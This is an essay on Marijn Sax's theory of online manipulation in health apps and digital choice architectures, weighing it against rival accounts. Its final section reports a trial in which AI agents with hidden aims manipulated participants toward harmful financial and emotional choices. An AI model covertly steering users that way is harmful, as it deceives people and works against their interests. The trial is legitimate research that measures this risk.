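# Marijn Sax on online manipulation and autonomy

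## The problem Sax addresses and the account Sax began from

Marijn Sax is a philosopher who studies how apps and websites influence the people who use them. Sax mainly asks which attempts to steer behaviour through digital design are legitimate. Influencing someone is not wrong in itself. A running app that reminds its user to go out on a rainy evening influences that person, and may be doing exactly what they installed it for. Sax uses the concept of manipulation to build a standard that separates such help from steering that mainly serves the company behind the app.

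Sax is a philosopher and an assistant professor at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law. The fullest statement of Sax's position is a doctoral dissertation, *Between Empowerment and Manipulation* (2021), which Kluwer Law International also published as a book. It examines popular for-profit health apps, such as the calorie counter MyFitnessPal and the meditation app Headspace. Sax chose them because everybody wants to be healthy, which makes health a powerful thing to promise and to exploit. The last chapter proposes interpreting key terms of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive commercial practices towards consumers, so that they would cover manipulative apps.

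Much of Sax's work since then has been on consumer law. In *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, Sax and three co-authors argued that digital markets make all consumers vulnerable, and that using technology to make them vulnerable is a model case of unfair practice. In a policy brief, *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Albert, Sax and Helberger ask the EU to ban design that structurally subjects users to a provider's commercial interests. Sax's philosophical concern has stayed the same, and the encyclopedia entry *Manipulation* (2025) still starts from the worry that digital environments are getting better at steering people without their quite noticing.

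### What sets a digital choice architecture apart

In 2008, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term "choice architecture" for the setting in which people make a decision. Their stock example is a cafeteria, where people tend to take the food at eye level, so whoever arranges the counter influences what they eat. Supermarkets have long worked this way. Somebody studies how shoppers behave, designs a layout, and uses the same one for everyone.

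A digital choice architecture is an app, site or platform whose design shapes the choices people make in it, and its operator can keep changing that design. The operator records what users tap, skip or linger on, analyses the data to find out which kinds of user respond to which elements, changes the design, and checks whether the desired behaviour follows. One common method is the A/B test, in which the operator shows two versions of a button or a message to two groups of users and compares the responses. A cafeteria manager could try something similar over a few weeks, but couldn't adjust the layout for each customer separately or while the customer is choosing. According to Sax, digital choice architectures can in principle become "continuous experiments in behavior adjustment or optimization". Most users know in a general way that this goes on, but few could say what data a particular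 app collects about them or how the operator uses it.

*Optimization of What?* (2021) describes an ordinary tool, a Google analytics service that lets developers track 500 distinct kinds of event inside an app and change the app's look for a chosen audience. Developers use such tools for purposes that depend on how the app makes money, whether through fees, advertising, extras, subscriptions or trading in user data. All of these earn more with more active users, so companies have a reason to optimise for engagement and, through it, for "conversion", which means turning users into profitable users. People who open a health app may well assume that it is optimised for their health.

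Outsiders cannot easily establish how far any one company goes. For Headspace, Sax relies largely on job advertisements, including one from October 2018 for a data analyst who would find "key levers" for growth, retention and revenue and help to design experiments. Sax concedes that such advertisements suggest a practice without proving it. They show what the company wanted to be able to do, which is enough to support Sax's claim that health apps have a manipulative *potential*, but not a charge that Headspace manipulated anybody.

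The difficulty is that the same technology can also do users a lot of good. A company may learn through its app that someone tends to abandon their diet on Friday nights. It can use this to send encouragement on Friday afternoon, or to offer a premium plan when their resolve is weakest. Sax holds that the conditions for empowering users largely overlap with the conditions for manipulating them. This is also why privacy is secondary in the dissertation. Limits on data collection leave a would-be manipulator with less data, but they don't settle which uses of data are wrong.

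### Persuasion and coercion

To explain what manipulation is, Sax begins with the forms of influence on either side of it, rational persuasion and coercion. To persuade someone rationally is to offer them reasons openly and leave the decision to them. A company does this when its app's upgrade page lists what the paid version adds, what it costs and how to cancel. Coercion leaves a person no acceptable alternative. A storage company would coerce a customer if it locked their only copies of ten years of family photographs until they signed up at a new, higher price. The customer could formally refuse, but refusal would not be a serious option.

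Both are straightforward. The customer with the locked photographs knows what is going on and could explain afterwards why they paid. Manipulation is less direct, and Sax describes it using an account by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum. They set it out at length in a law review article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), and more briefly for policymakers in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019).

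Roessler, a philosopher in Amsterdam, co-supervised Sax's dissertation. Nissenbaum, who works on information science at Cornell Tech in New York, sat on its committee and hosted Sax there as a visiting researcher. The opening note of *Online Manipulation* thanks Sax for comments. Sax therefore developed the account in conversation with them, and much of their agreement reflects assumptions they shared from the start.

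Susser and colleagues define persuasion slightly more widely than Sax does. Sax's ideal case of persuasion works by argument alone, while they also count open incentives that the target can turn down, such as a car dealer's offer of overtime pay to the sales team for working late. On their definition, every open influence is persuasion if the target can resist it and coercion if the target cannot, so manipulation has to be hidden.

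### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser and colleagues reach that conclusion. They define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". Both the influence and the hiding must be intentional. An influence is hidden if the target is not consciously aware of it, or if it defeats the assumptions people normally use to work out what is influencing them. An advertisement made to look like a news article is hidden in the second way, because readers see the text but take it for news.

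The definition fits the familiar experience of feeling *played*. People who discover that they have been manipulated feel this way because they did not understand their own reasons at the time, whereas people who give in to a threat feel used. Manipulators can lie, but they can also manipulate by saying only true things. For example, someone who is losing an argument with a partner may weaken the partner's resolve by mentioning, as if in passing, an unrelated matter the partner feels guilty about.

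Nudges are the small changes to a choice architecture that Thaler and Sunstein recommend, and Susser and colleagues think only some of them are manipulative. They regard a nutrition label as harmless because it is open about its purpose and helps people think. Placing healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative in their view, because it relies on a bias the diner is unaware of. They add that a manipulative nudge may still be justified if it does enough good.

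According to Susser and colleagues, the main way to influence a person without the person noticing is to exploit vulnerabilities in how people decide. Nearly everyone shares some of these, such as the tendency to give too much weight to the first number they see. Others come from a person's social position, for instance from poverty or discrimination, or from their own history, habits and fears. These vulnerabilities can compound each other. Susser and colleagues point out that many communities of colour in the United States live under closer surveillance than white communities do, so more information is available about their members' individual weaknesses.

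The two articles give vulnerability slightly different places in the definition of manipulation. In *Online Manipulation*, hiddenness is the only strictly necessary condition. Exploiting a vulnerability is the means, and precise targeting makes the manipulation worse. The shorter article includes the exploitation of vulnerabilities in the definition itself. A hidden influence that exploited no weakness would therefore count as manipulation only under the first definition. The difference matters little in practice, since the authors use "vulnerability" so broadly that a mere lack of information qualifies.

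### Three cases

Another complication is that manipulation is a success concept, meaning that nobody has been manipulated unless the influence took effect. Showing that it did requires knowing what went on in the targets' minds, and outsiders rarely know this. Susser and colleagues therefore judge *manipulative practices*, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. They apply this idea to three cases.

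In May 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook strategy document. The report said that Facebook could tell from posts, pictures and other activity when users as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless", and that advertisers could reach them at those moments. Facebook called the report misleading and denied that it offered tools to target people by their emotional state. The three authors consider the practice as reported manipulative "beyond any doubt", because it is designed to exploit a weakness, it targets individuals, and few teenagers would know why they saw that advertisement at that moment.

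The case of the political firm Cambridge Analytica raises the opposite problem. A few hundred thousand people took a personality quiz on Facebook, and through a feature that exposed their friends' accounts, the firm obtained data on as many as 87 million users. It claimed to hold "psychographic" profiles of some 220 million American voters (covering personality traits such as how much a person tends to worry) and to fit political messages to them. Susser and colleagues take it as known that the firm did this and classify the practice as manipulative, though they admit that the size of its effect is unknown. Their evidence deserves some caution, because much of it comes from a sales talk by the chief executive and statements by a whistleblower, both of whom had reasons to make the method sound formidable. Susser and colleagues also write that the efforts "worked, at some level", which is more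 than they show, but their verdict on the practice does not depend on whether it worked.

The ride-hailing company Uber is the most instructive case because Susser and colleagues reach a mixed verdict on it. Uber treats its drivers as independent contractors and cannot simply order them to work, so it steers them through the app. Some of its maps of busy areas blended current demand with predicted demand, and drivers who followed them might find no extra fares. Susser and colleagues consider this clearly manipulative. Uber also lined up the next ride before the current one had ended, which made it a little harder to stop. They do not find this obviously manipulative, since drivers could see what was happening. Drivers who tried to log off might also receive a message that they were $10 short of earning $330. The sum was arbitrary, and the message exploited a well-documented human weakness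 for reaching goals. Susser and colleagues still conclude that it was not manipulation, because it was neither hidden nor significantly targeted. They would worry if Uber secretly timed such messages for days when a driver's bills were due.

On this account, a company can deliberately exploit a known weakness for profit without manipulating anyone, provided it does so openly. The account allows for other objections to Uber's conduct. Still, a reader who thinks "manipulation" was the right word for the $10 message has a reason to doubt the definition.

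### Why digital technology makes it easier

None of this requires a computer, and the three authors know that worries about manipulative advertising are much older than the internet. They give several reasons for thinking that information technology has made the problem worse. Constant data collection easily reveals people's vulnerabilities, including some that show up only in patterns across whole populations and that the individuals themselves could not see. Digital platforms then let manipulators act on what the data reveal. A push notification can arrive at the hour when its recipient is most likely to give in, whereas people see a billboard only when they happen to drive past. Scale also matters, because a human manipulator can study only so many people, while Facebook already had more than two billion monthly users in 2019.

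Their remaining argument is that people tend to stop noticing familiar technology. They look through a device as they look through glasses, and attend to the message or map on the screen. Susser and colleagues infer that influences exerted through such devices are often hidden as well. On its own, this seems to me the weakest of their reasons.

People can stop noticing a phone and still notice a message on its screen, so being used to a device is not enough to hide the influence exerted through it. Uber's drivers were surely used to the app, but they still saw the $10 message for what it was.

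### What Sax keeps

Sax adopts most of this account, quoting the three authors' description of a manipulator as someone who "infiltrates" another person's decision-making and bends it to the manipulator's own ends. Sax agrees that manipulation is intentional, works through people's weaknesses, and threatens their autonomy. Sax also follows the three authors in looking at practices more than single acts, and applies the idea to whole digital environments and the relationships that companies build with returning users.

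One change is mostly in vocabulary. In *Optimization of What?*, Sax prefers "exploitable characteristics" to "vulnerabilities" because lawyers often use the older term only for a fixed list of weaknesses, such as youth, old age or infirmity. Companies can also exploit characteristics that are not on such a list, such as an ordinary adult's wish to be healthy.

The open disagreement is over whether manipulation must be hidden. Sax accepts that manipulators usually try to conceal what they are doing and that manipulation tends to work best when concealed, but denies that it stops being manipulation once the target recognizes it.

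## Sax's four conditions for manipulation

Sax set out a rival definition in *Optimization of What?* and repeated it almost word for word in the dissertation. According to Sax, infiltrating another person's decision-making amounts to manipulation when four things are true:

1. The manipulator does it intentionally.
2. The manipulator makes use of the other person for the manipulator's own ends, and either disregards that person's true interests or serves them only for strategic reasons.
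3. The manipulator targets exploitable characteristics of the person, which the manipulator may know of, presume or infer.
4. The manipulator never announces or emphasizes the attempt, though it may still succeed if the target discovers it.

An influence is manipulative only if all four conditions are present. In the dissertation, Sax adds that an influence with only two or three of them does not count as a little bit of manipulation.

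Sax uses a scene from old Westerns to show that using someone as a pawn is not enough to count as manipulation. A bandit ties someone to the railway track in plain sight to force the driver of an approaching train to stop. The bandit uses the captive but doesn't manipulate them, because the captive has no decision to make. The plan does depend on a decision by the driver, but the driver can see what is going on and has no acceptable alternative to braking, so this is closer to coercion.

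### What the conditions require and exclude

Sax thinks manipulation has to be intentional, so it makes no sense to say that one person manipulated another by accident. People who feel manipulated when nobody meant to manipulate them are, on this account, mistaken. An app exchanges millions of messages with its users, so Sax looks for the intention in the design of the whole environment rather than in each message.

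A manipulator can meet the condition about ends and still take good care of the target. Sax describes such a manipulator as "encapsulating" the target's interests, which means serving them only because, and only as far as, this serves the manipulator's own ends. A fitness company may sincerely hope that a subscriber loses five kilos, because subscribers who see results renew. If the company learned that disappointed subscribers renewed just as often, it would have no reason to care about the five kilos. Sax counts encapsulating someone's interests as a form of disregard, so manipulators need not intend harm, and their targets can end up better off. People who influence others out of real concern for them do not meet the condition.

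Manipulators look for exploitable characteristics because they are reasonably sure that the target would not fully cooperate if simply asked. They need to know which "buttons to push". These include the biases that behavioural economists study, but Sax also includes basic needs, such as the needs for love and health, which are not defects in thinking. Susser and colleagues write of "decision-making vulnerabilities", which describes biases better than basic needs. In the dissertation, Sax keeps the word "vulnerability" despite its narrow legal sense, but defines it to cover anything about a person that a manipulator can exploit. In the 2025 encyclopedia entry, Sax writes of exploitable "weaknesses or circumstances", which would also cover a temporary shortage of money.

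The term is so broad that the condition is easy to meet. A seller who only gives reasons and lets the buyer weigh them doesn't meet it, but few sellers do only that, and almost any sales pitch appeals to some need or worry. The distinction between manipulation and ordinary selling therefore has to rest mostly on the other conditions.

The requirement that manipulators never announce what they are doing is weaker than Susser and colleagues' requirement that manipulation be hidden. An app would fail to meet it by displaying a notice with its Friday evening offer saying that it chose this moment because the user tends to give in on Fridays. But an influence can still meet the requirement if the user has seen through it. In a December 2023 interview with the University of Amsterdam, Sax described being susceptible to online manipulation despite knowing how it works.

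### Why Sax gives no list of techniques

Philosophers often begin by asking whether manipulation is a kind of deception, but Sax's definition names no technique. Sax expects readers to find the definition unclear for that reason, and replies that real manipulators start from what they want and look for anything that will get it, rather than starting from a set of techniques. This is a good description of companies that run many experiments on their apps at once and keep whatever changes behaviour, since they need not know *why* a change works, and it means that any list of forbidden tricks would soon be out of date.

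Someone with a thoroughly manipulative attitude may choose a method that isn't manipulation, such as coercion. Sax admits that the resulting picture is messy, and says this is because the industry itself is messy.

Others doubt that any list of necessary conditions can capture manipulation. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, surveys existing attempts and offers a new theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) outlines it, influences are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble the clearest cases. Exploiting a psychological weakness and lacking transparency both count towards manipulation, but neither is strictly necessary. On Cohen's view, an influence with three of Sax's four features could easily be manipulative to some extent.

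Sax would answer that the definition is "technical", meant to pick out one kind of wrong that deserves special attention, not to cover everything people call manipulation. That is reasonable for a definition used to judge apps. But it also means that Sax cannot rely very heavily on what people would ordinarily say, as the bandit example does.

### Headspace and MyFitnessPal

Sax tests the definition on health apps, using evidence from the late 2010s. We can infer little from it about how those apps work today.

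Headspace gave away a few basic meditation sessions and sold the rest, either by subscription or in themed packs such as "Coping with Cravings" and "Coping with Cancer". There is little doubt that the company designed the app intentionally. It advertised for the data analyst mentioned earlier and for a head of growth who would have a "bias towards experimentation" and keep "optimizing conversion and retention". A 2017 *Forbes* article reported that Headspace used data to find out what turned new users into regulars and when listeners stopped paying attention. Sax warns that the job advertisements are not proof, because employees may not have done the work described.

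Disregard for users' interests is harder to show, because a health app may well make its users healthier. Sax does not dispute this, but argues that a company which tries to maximize everyone's engagement isn't aiming at health, so any improvement in health is a by-product. The best example is MyFitnessPal. Sax cites research by Eikey and colleagues on users who have or have had eating disorders. Such an app can trigger harmful eating habits in these users, though it may help some of them. A company whose first aim was health would not want all of them to open the app as often as possible.

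Sax answers the objection that people with eating disorders are a special case by arguing that health ideals of the kind these apps circulate can themselves contribute to eating disorders. Sax cites a review which found that exposure to such ideals in the media predicts disordered eating in young women, and Deborah Lupton's research with Australian women, some of whom reported frustration, guilt and a fear of becoming too controlled when they used food-tracking apps. The argument requires only that engagement fails to serve users' health often enough for a company concerned with health to notice, not that most users suffer in this way.

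Sax doubts that the threat of losing dissatisfied users will close this gap, because competition only forces a company to *convince* users that it serves their interests. Users who cannot see how an app influences them are in a poor position to tell whether it actually serves them.

To show that these apps target exploitable characteristics, Sax points to their data analysis and the way they talk about health. MyFitnessPal's blog filled about 80 per cent of the home screen and treated headphones, alarm clocks and skincare as matters of health. In 2015, an advertising agency told other advertisers that there was an "extreme desire for health and wellness" and billions of dollars in profits to be made from it. Sax suggests that apps may even create such characteristics by teaching people to worry about their health all day, and then sell them something to address that worry.

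The blog also provides the best evidence of concealment. A post about a day in the life of a yoga teacher was an advertisement for skincare products, and one about playlists advertised a brand of headphones. Communication researchers have found that most readers do not recognize advertisements of this kind, and Sax assumes that people in the business know this. The case against Headspace is weaker. Sax argues that its soft colours and smiling cartoon figures make the service feel very simple to users, and so keep its data analysis out of sight. But most well-designed software hides its workings, and the designers of a meditation app have an obvious reason to make it look calm.

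The evidence is weakest on targeting. A "key lever" for growth in the job advertisements could be an insecurity that makes people buy, or just a better course for beginners. Most of the evidence on data analysis also concerns Headspace, while the disguised advertisements and the danger to vulnerable users concern MyFitnessPal. The definition requires all four features in the same app, so neither company's record clearly meets it, and the evidence shows at most a potential for manipulation.

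### Ordinary commerce and the billboard

Companies set out to make money from their customers, and many serve customers' interests only as far as doing so is profitable. Sax accepts that commerce in general therefore meets the conditions on intention and ends. Sax argues that the definition still does not condemn all business, because a commercial practice becomes manipulative only when the company also tries to find and target exploitable characteristics and to *obfuscate* its intention and methods. In the dissertation, Sax also does not require health apps to serve only their users' interests, because this would rule out all legitimate business in health.

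This reply depends on a stronger condition than the one in the definition, which requires only that the manipulator never announce the attempt. Suppose a baker props the shop door open so that the smell of bread reaches the street. The baker does this deliberately, wants to sell bread, appeals to passersby's hunger, and puts up no sign to explain it. This seems to count as manipulation under Sax's stated definition. If manipulation instead requires an attempt to obfuscate, the baker isn't manipulating anyone, because anyone can smell the bread and guess why the door is open.

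Sax returns to the weaker condition in a footnote about billboards, attached to the sentence that introduces the stronger one. A company puts up a billboard intentionally and for its own gain. It aims the billboard at some desire or fear of passersby, and doesn't print on it that it is trying to earn as much from them as possible. Sax concedes that, strictly speaking, this could be called manipulation, but thinks it deserves much less scrutiny than a health app. A billboard shows everyone the same message, while an app can adapt to each user over months.

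This is a good reason for regulators to worry about apps before billboards, but it doesn't settle whether billboards manipulate people. That matters because Sax uses "manipulation" only for moral wrongs. If billboards manipulate people, a roadside advertisement for ice cream wrongs every driver who gives in to it.

Some philosophers would accept something close to this. Sax cites Roger Crisp as arguing that nearly all advertising is at least slightly manipulative. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Robert Arrington, who argued that advertising very rarely manipulates its audience, and Michael Phillips, who collected evidence that critics vastly overestimate its power. In the dissertation, Sax leaves the question open and allows that most advertising may be manipulative "to a certain degree".

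Sax could avoid the problem by making the attempt to obfuscate part of the definition. Everyone recognizes a billboard as an advertisement, whereas the post about the yoga teacher was disguised as something else. The change would bring Sax closer to Susser and colleagues, but they would still disagree about manipulators who try to hide what they are doing and fail.

### Manipulating people for their own good

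People also talk about manipulating those they love. Sax gives the example of a parent who "manipulated" a daughter, Beth, into staying home to do her homework when she wanted to go out with friends. In another example, someone "manipulated" a partner, Gerry, into having sex after a long time without it. According to Sax, neither case is manipulation, because the supposed manipulator acts out of care for the other person. Sax sees nothing morally wrong with either act, and so considers it a strength of the definition that it excludes them.

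Sax uses a moralized concept of manipulation, one that counts something as manipulation only if it is morally wrong. For Sax, manipulation is always a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it counts against an action, though other considerations can outweigh it. Sax thinks philosophers disagree about whether to use a moralized concept partly because they have different projects. Someone studying how people use the word will find many innocent uses and will probably prefer a neutral concept, whereas someone judging a technology needs a standard to judge it by.

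Sax mentions two philosophers, Sarah Buss and Allen Wood, who treat manipulation as a neutral concept. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Buss holds that manipulation and deception pervade human life and are often benign or even valuable, with romantic love as the main example. Someone who waits a day before answering a message to avoid seeming too keen is arguably manipulating the other person a little, and few people would object.

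Wood argues, as a point of method, that we should condemn things by pointing to facts that give us reason to condemn them, so it helps to have words that describe those facts without implying a judgment. If "murder" means wrongful homicide, the word doesn't help us decide whether a particular killing was wrong. Likewise, if manipulation is wrong by definition, calling an app manipulative is no use until we have shown independently that the app does something wrong.

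Wood's objection does little to undermine the four conditions, because none of them includes wrongness. Before forming any moral opinion of a company, we can ask whether it targets its users' insecurities or disguises its advertisements, though the idea of a person's "true interests" is harder to keep morally neutral. But the objection does apply to Sax's discussion of loved ones. Sax defends the boundary of the concept there by appealing to the judgement that these cases aren't wrong, and that judgement needs its own argument.

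It isn't obviously correct, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, until a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The friend may well have done the right thing. Even so, it would have been better to help her some other way, which is what we would expect if the manipulation were a pro tanto wrong outweighed by something more important. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, goes further and counts manipulation among the most common wrongs people do to one another, "especially to friends and loved ones".

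Sax's example of Gerry is also less innocent than Sax supposes. A person can love a partner and still disregard what the partner wants on a particular night. Whoever "manipulated" Gerry may have been pursuing their own ends by exploiting his weaknesses without telling him, which would meet all four conditions. Love takes an action outside the definition only if the person is also acting for the partner's sake on that occasion.

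Suppose a public health agency built an app that secretly played on people's insecurities about their weight, purely for the sake of their health. On Sax's definition this would not be manipulation, since the agency would be serving its users' interests for their own sake. Susser and colleagues would call it manipulation and then ask whether the benefits justified it. Their approach seems better because it requires the agency to justify its methods. Sax could keep the four conditions as an account of *self-serving* manipulation, the kind that commercial apps have most reason to practise, without claiming that well-meant manipulation wrongs nobody.

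## Whether manipulation must be hidden or intended

Sax agrees with Susser and colleagues about most of what manipulators do, but they disagree about whether people can know they are being manipulated. This affects what we should ask of companies, because if manipulation ends once users understand it, a company could end it by explaining it to them.

### The authorship argument

The case for hiddenness starts from the idea that people at least partly author their decisions. Susser and colleagues accept that nobody decides free of outside influence, so they take authorship to mean treating one's own reasons as the ones that settle the matter. Someone who notices that a friend wants them to do something can weigh that wish, then follow, discount or resist it, and can explain their choice afterwards. An influence they never notice affects the decision without entering their deliberation, and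 their explanation will leave it out. Susser and colleagues conclude that only a hidden influence can take authorship away. Since they think this loss distinguishes manipulation from other kinds of influence, they hold that manipulation has to be hidden.

They illustrate this with someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one version, friends parade the finest martinis in front of this person, who gives in. In the other, friends who know the person worries about gaining weight share articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will probably see them, and the person decides not to drink. On this account, only the second group of friends manipulate the person, even though they bring about what the person agrees is the better decision. In the first version, the person saw what the friends were doing, struggled with the temptation, and made the final choice.

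Philosophers have offered examples of open manipulation, such as Satan tempting Christ in the wilderness, or an employee openly trying to make a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, relapse to beat her to a promotion. Susser and colleagues reply that, in every such case, a target who cannot resist is coerced, and one who can resist but doesn't has simply acted on bad reasons.

That answer is too quick. Resistance comes in degrees, and the employee has picked the temptation his colleague finds hardest to resist. If she could have resisted it, even barely, the account's definitions imply that he *persuaded* her, like the car dealer who offers overtime pay. Susser and colleagues can condemn him on other grounds, but they cannot call him manipulative, though most people would probably call him that first.

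The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised another difficulty, which is specifying what has to be hidden. A smoker sees the gruesome picture on a cigarette packet but may know nothing about the psychology that makes it work. Susser and colleagues reply that people act on reliable assumptions. The smoker correctly assumes that health officials want to discourage smoking and are using disgust to do it. If the alcohol lobby had paid the officials in the hope that smokers would start drinking instead, the influence would be hidden in the relevant sense.

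### The data scientist who can still be steered

Sax replies by imagining a Headspace user who once worked in the company's data science department and knows all its techniques. Sax finds it implausible that this knowledge makes the user immune to them. If Headspace has worked out what the user is susceptible to, and when, it can still sometimes steer the user's behaviour.

Susser and colleagues can accept this. As Sax reads them, they would say that the influence has become something other than manipulation. Sax grants that the scientist may keep part of the authorship, since the scientist can explain that Headspace spotted a particular insecurity and timed an offer to match it. But Sax objects that this knowledge isn't the most important thing about the case. Headspace has still built a system that looks for people's weak points and uses them to sell subscriptions, and Sax thinks people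 don't want to be subjected to such a system whether or not they understand it.

The example is less decisive than it looks, because someone can know how an app works without noticing what it is doing at a given moment. Susser and colleagues remark that even very tech-savvy people probably spend little time thinking about what goes on inside their devices. If the scientist taps on an offer at the end of a bad day without thinking about its timing, the influence was arguably hidden. The example counts against their view only if the scientist sees exactly what Headspace is doing and gives in anyway.

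In that version, the two sides could agree on every fact about the scientist and still disagree, mainly about whether "manipulation" should name the wrong of undermining people's authorship of their decisions or the wrong of building systems to exploit them. One factual question remains, which is how much noticing an influence helps people resist it. If noticing rarely helped, the authorship argument would look weaker, because people could weigh an influence and still usually give in to it.

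Sax's choice seems better for judging companies. Headspace does the same thing to all its users, so our verdict on the company shouldn't depend on how alert each user is. Susser and colleagues come close to accepting this when they discuss manipulative practices rather than single cases, because there they ask whether the influencer was *trying* to conceal something. A clumsy attempt that every user saw through could still count as manipulative. The two accounts then differ mainly over practices that nobody tries to hide, such as Uber's message to drivers who were $10 short of a target.

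### Concealment and disclosure

Sax's position on such open practices is unclear, because Sax wavers between requiring silence and requiring an attempt to obfuscate. In the dissertation, Sax describes the account as merely the claim that manipulators attempt to keep their manipulation hidden. Sax uses similar words in the 2025 encyclopedia entry, but to summarize what philosophers tend to agree on.

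In the dissertation, Sax counts it as an advantage that the account doesn't have to explain what hiddenness is, since it doesn't require the influence to be completely hidden. But an attempt to hide must still be an attempt to hide something, so Sunstein's question about what is hidden comes back. Headspace doesn't hide its notifications from the people who receive them, and it could not easily hide that it wants their money, since most adults assume that of any company. That leaves the technique, meaning how the company chose this message for this user at this moment, and Sax would do well to say so.

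The fourth condition also has a strange consequence for disclosure. If the diet app's Friday evening offer included a line explaining its timing, the offer would no longer be manipulative on the hidden-influence account, provided the user read and understood the line. A paragraph in the terms of service would not be enough, because hardly anyone has the terms in mind when an offer arrives.

Sax's argument about the data scientist suggests that the company's disclosure changes little. The app still looks for users' weak moments and uses them to sell, and users now know roughly what the scientist knew. Yet on a literal reading of the fourth condition, the company is no longer manipulating anyone, because it has announced what it is doing. On the same reading, it would still be manipulating users if a whistleblower had told them exactly the same thing instead.

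Sax could avoid this by treating concealment as a common feature of manipulation rather than a requirement. Disclosure might then help some users resist, but it would not excuse the company, which would still have to stop targeting users' weak moments. However, the definition would lose one of the criteria that exclude ordinary advertising.

### Guilt trips and careless influence

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, also rejects the hiddenness requirement in *(Online) Manipulation* (2021). He borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father, Mike, considers too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike hides nothing, but Klenk thinks he plainly manipulates her.

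A digital example is closer to Sax's own. Zaire advises clients on social media marketing and is an expert in behavioural targeting. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why they appear and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

Klenk also objects that the hiddenness requirement makes manipulation depend on how sharp or lucky the target is. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, the requirement implies that the salesman did not manipulate the buyer. Klenk worries that this makes victims partly responsible for failing to see through the trick, and encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining companies.

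The point about the buyer is weaker than Klenk suggests. Whether a liar has deceived someone also depends on whether that person believed the lie, and nobody finds this puzzling. The worry about education is more serious, but Susser and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their own account, arguing that because people cannot see these influences, we can't leave them to protect themselves.

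Klenk proposes that manipulation is *careless* influence. Manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and choose a method without caring whether it reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing so. They may be meticulous in every other way. To find out whether Headspace's reminders are manipulative, we would ask whether its designers would have chosen them even if they had shown users no reason to meditate. If so, the reminders are manipulative. (Klenk's own sentence has the answer the wrong way round, but the definition leaves no doubt.)

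Klenk's concept of manipulation covers a great deal, including many parents' dealings with small children and very many sales. Klenk can accept this because the concept, unlike Sax's, is not moralized.

Klenk's criticism of hiddenness does not damage Sax's main argument, since Sax makes much the same point with the data scientist. Klenk's examples are harder for Sax to handle. Sax can agree with Klenk about Zaire, provided the advertisers meet the other conditions. But Mike seems to be acting out of concern for his daughter, so on Sax's definition he isn't manipulating her, however hard he tries to make her feel guilty. The employee who tempts a recovering alcoholic is acting for himself and exploiting a weakness, but in Klenk's retelling he makes no secret of his intentions. If that counts as announcing them, Sax has to agree with Susser and colleagues that this is not manipulation, which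 is awkward because Sax thinks manipulation is wrong because it exploits people's weaknesses.

Klenk's account of manipulation requires less intention than Sax's. Careless manipulators must still be trying to get someone to do something, but they need not be pursuing their own ends or looking for a weakness.

Zard (2024), in *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising*, tries to combine carelessness with hiddenness. Zard defines a manipulator as someone who deliberately and successfully influences another person, and who either intends some aspect of the influence to stay hidden or disregards that it is hidden. Zard points out that an influence can be open while the way it works stays hidden. Someone who belittles a partner to get their way may not be deliberately concealing anything, or even thinking about how the remarks work.

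This is useful for judging companies, because a regulator would not have to show that anyone planned to keep users unaware. But it doesn't settle the dispute. Zard holds that an influence is not manipulative if its targets can become conscious of the vulnerability it exploits, so by that standard the fully alert data scientist is still not manipulated. The phrase "some aspect" is also very broad. Few smokers know exactly how a gruesome picture affects them, and health officials may not care whether they do, so the cigarette warning seems to count as manipulation if it works.

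### From single users to whole environments

Manipulation is a success concept, meaning that an influence manipulates someone only if it works on them, so evidence about a company alone cannot establish that it manipulated a user. Success is also hard to define. Susser and colleagues hold that a hidden influence can manipulate people who would have made the same choice without it, because it interferes with how they decide. A company's A/B test could therefore miss some of the people the company manipulated, since the test only compares what users did.

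Sax considers it hopeless to check every interaction between an app and its users, since a popular app has hundreds of millions of interactions. The dissertation adds that checking them would tell us little anyway, because users develop a relationship with an app over months and often no single message explains the effect. Sax therefore asks whether the app is a manipulative environment, meaning that its owner designs and runs it in a way that lets us be almost certain it will manipulate at least some users. An app can meet this definition even if it doesn't manipulate all of them.

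A hypothetical example shows why this helps. Suppose an app has 10 million users and successfully manipulates 0.1 per cent of them, or 10,000 people. An investigator who examined 1,000 users at random would expect to find one manipulated user, but would have a better than one in three chance of finding none. They could easily conclude that the app was harmless.

But the same arithmetic makes "at least some users" a very easy condition to meet. If a clumsy reminder happened to work on the insecurities of one user in a million, it would affect about ten people in this app and probably nobody in an app with 500 users. An app can't be manipulative just because it has many users. Sax also requires the design to reveal a manipulative intent and to use manipulative strategies, and that requirement must mostly determine which apps count as manipulative.

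The claim that such strategies will work on anyone is also an empirical assumption. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025), a randomized trial with 233 participants, provides some relevant evidence, though Sax does not use it. Participants discussed financial or emotional decisions with one of three AI agents: a neutral one, one with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and one with the same aim and a set of psychological tactics. In the financial decisions, about 62 per cent of those who talked to the agent with only the hidden aim moved towards the harmful option, compared with 36 per cent for the neutral agent. In the emotional decisions, the figures were about 42 and 13 per cent.

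The agent with the extra tactics did no better than the one with only the aim, which fits Sax's view that manipulators start from what they want and find the means as they go. Discussing a made-up decision is very different from using a health app for months, so we cannot use the trial to estimate how many users such an app would steer. The trial does show how we can know that manipulation has occurred without knowing who was manipulated. More than a third of the people who discussed money with the neutral agent shifted in the same direction, so nobody could say which of the people who talked to the manipulative agents had changed their minds because of the manipulation.

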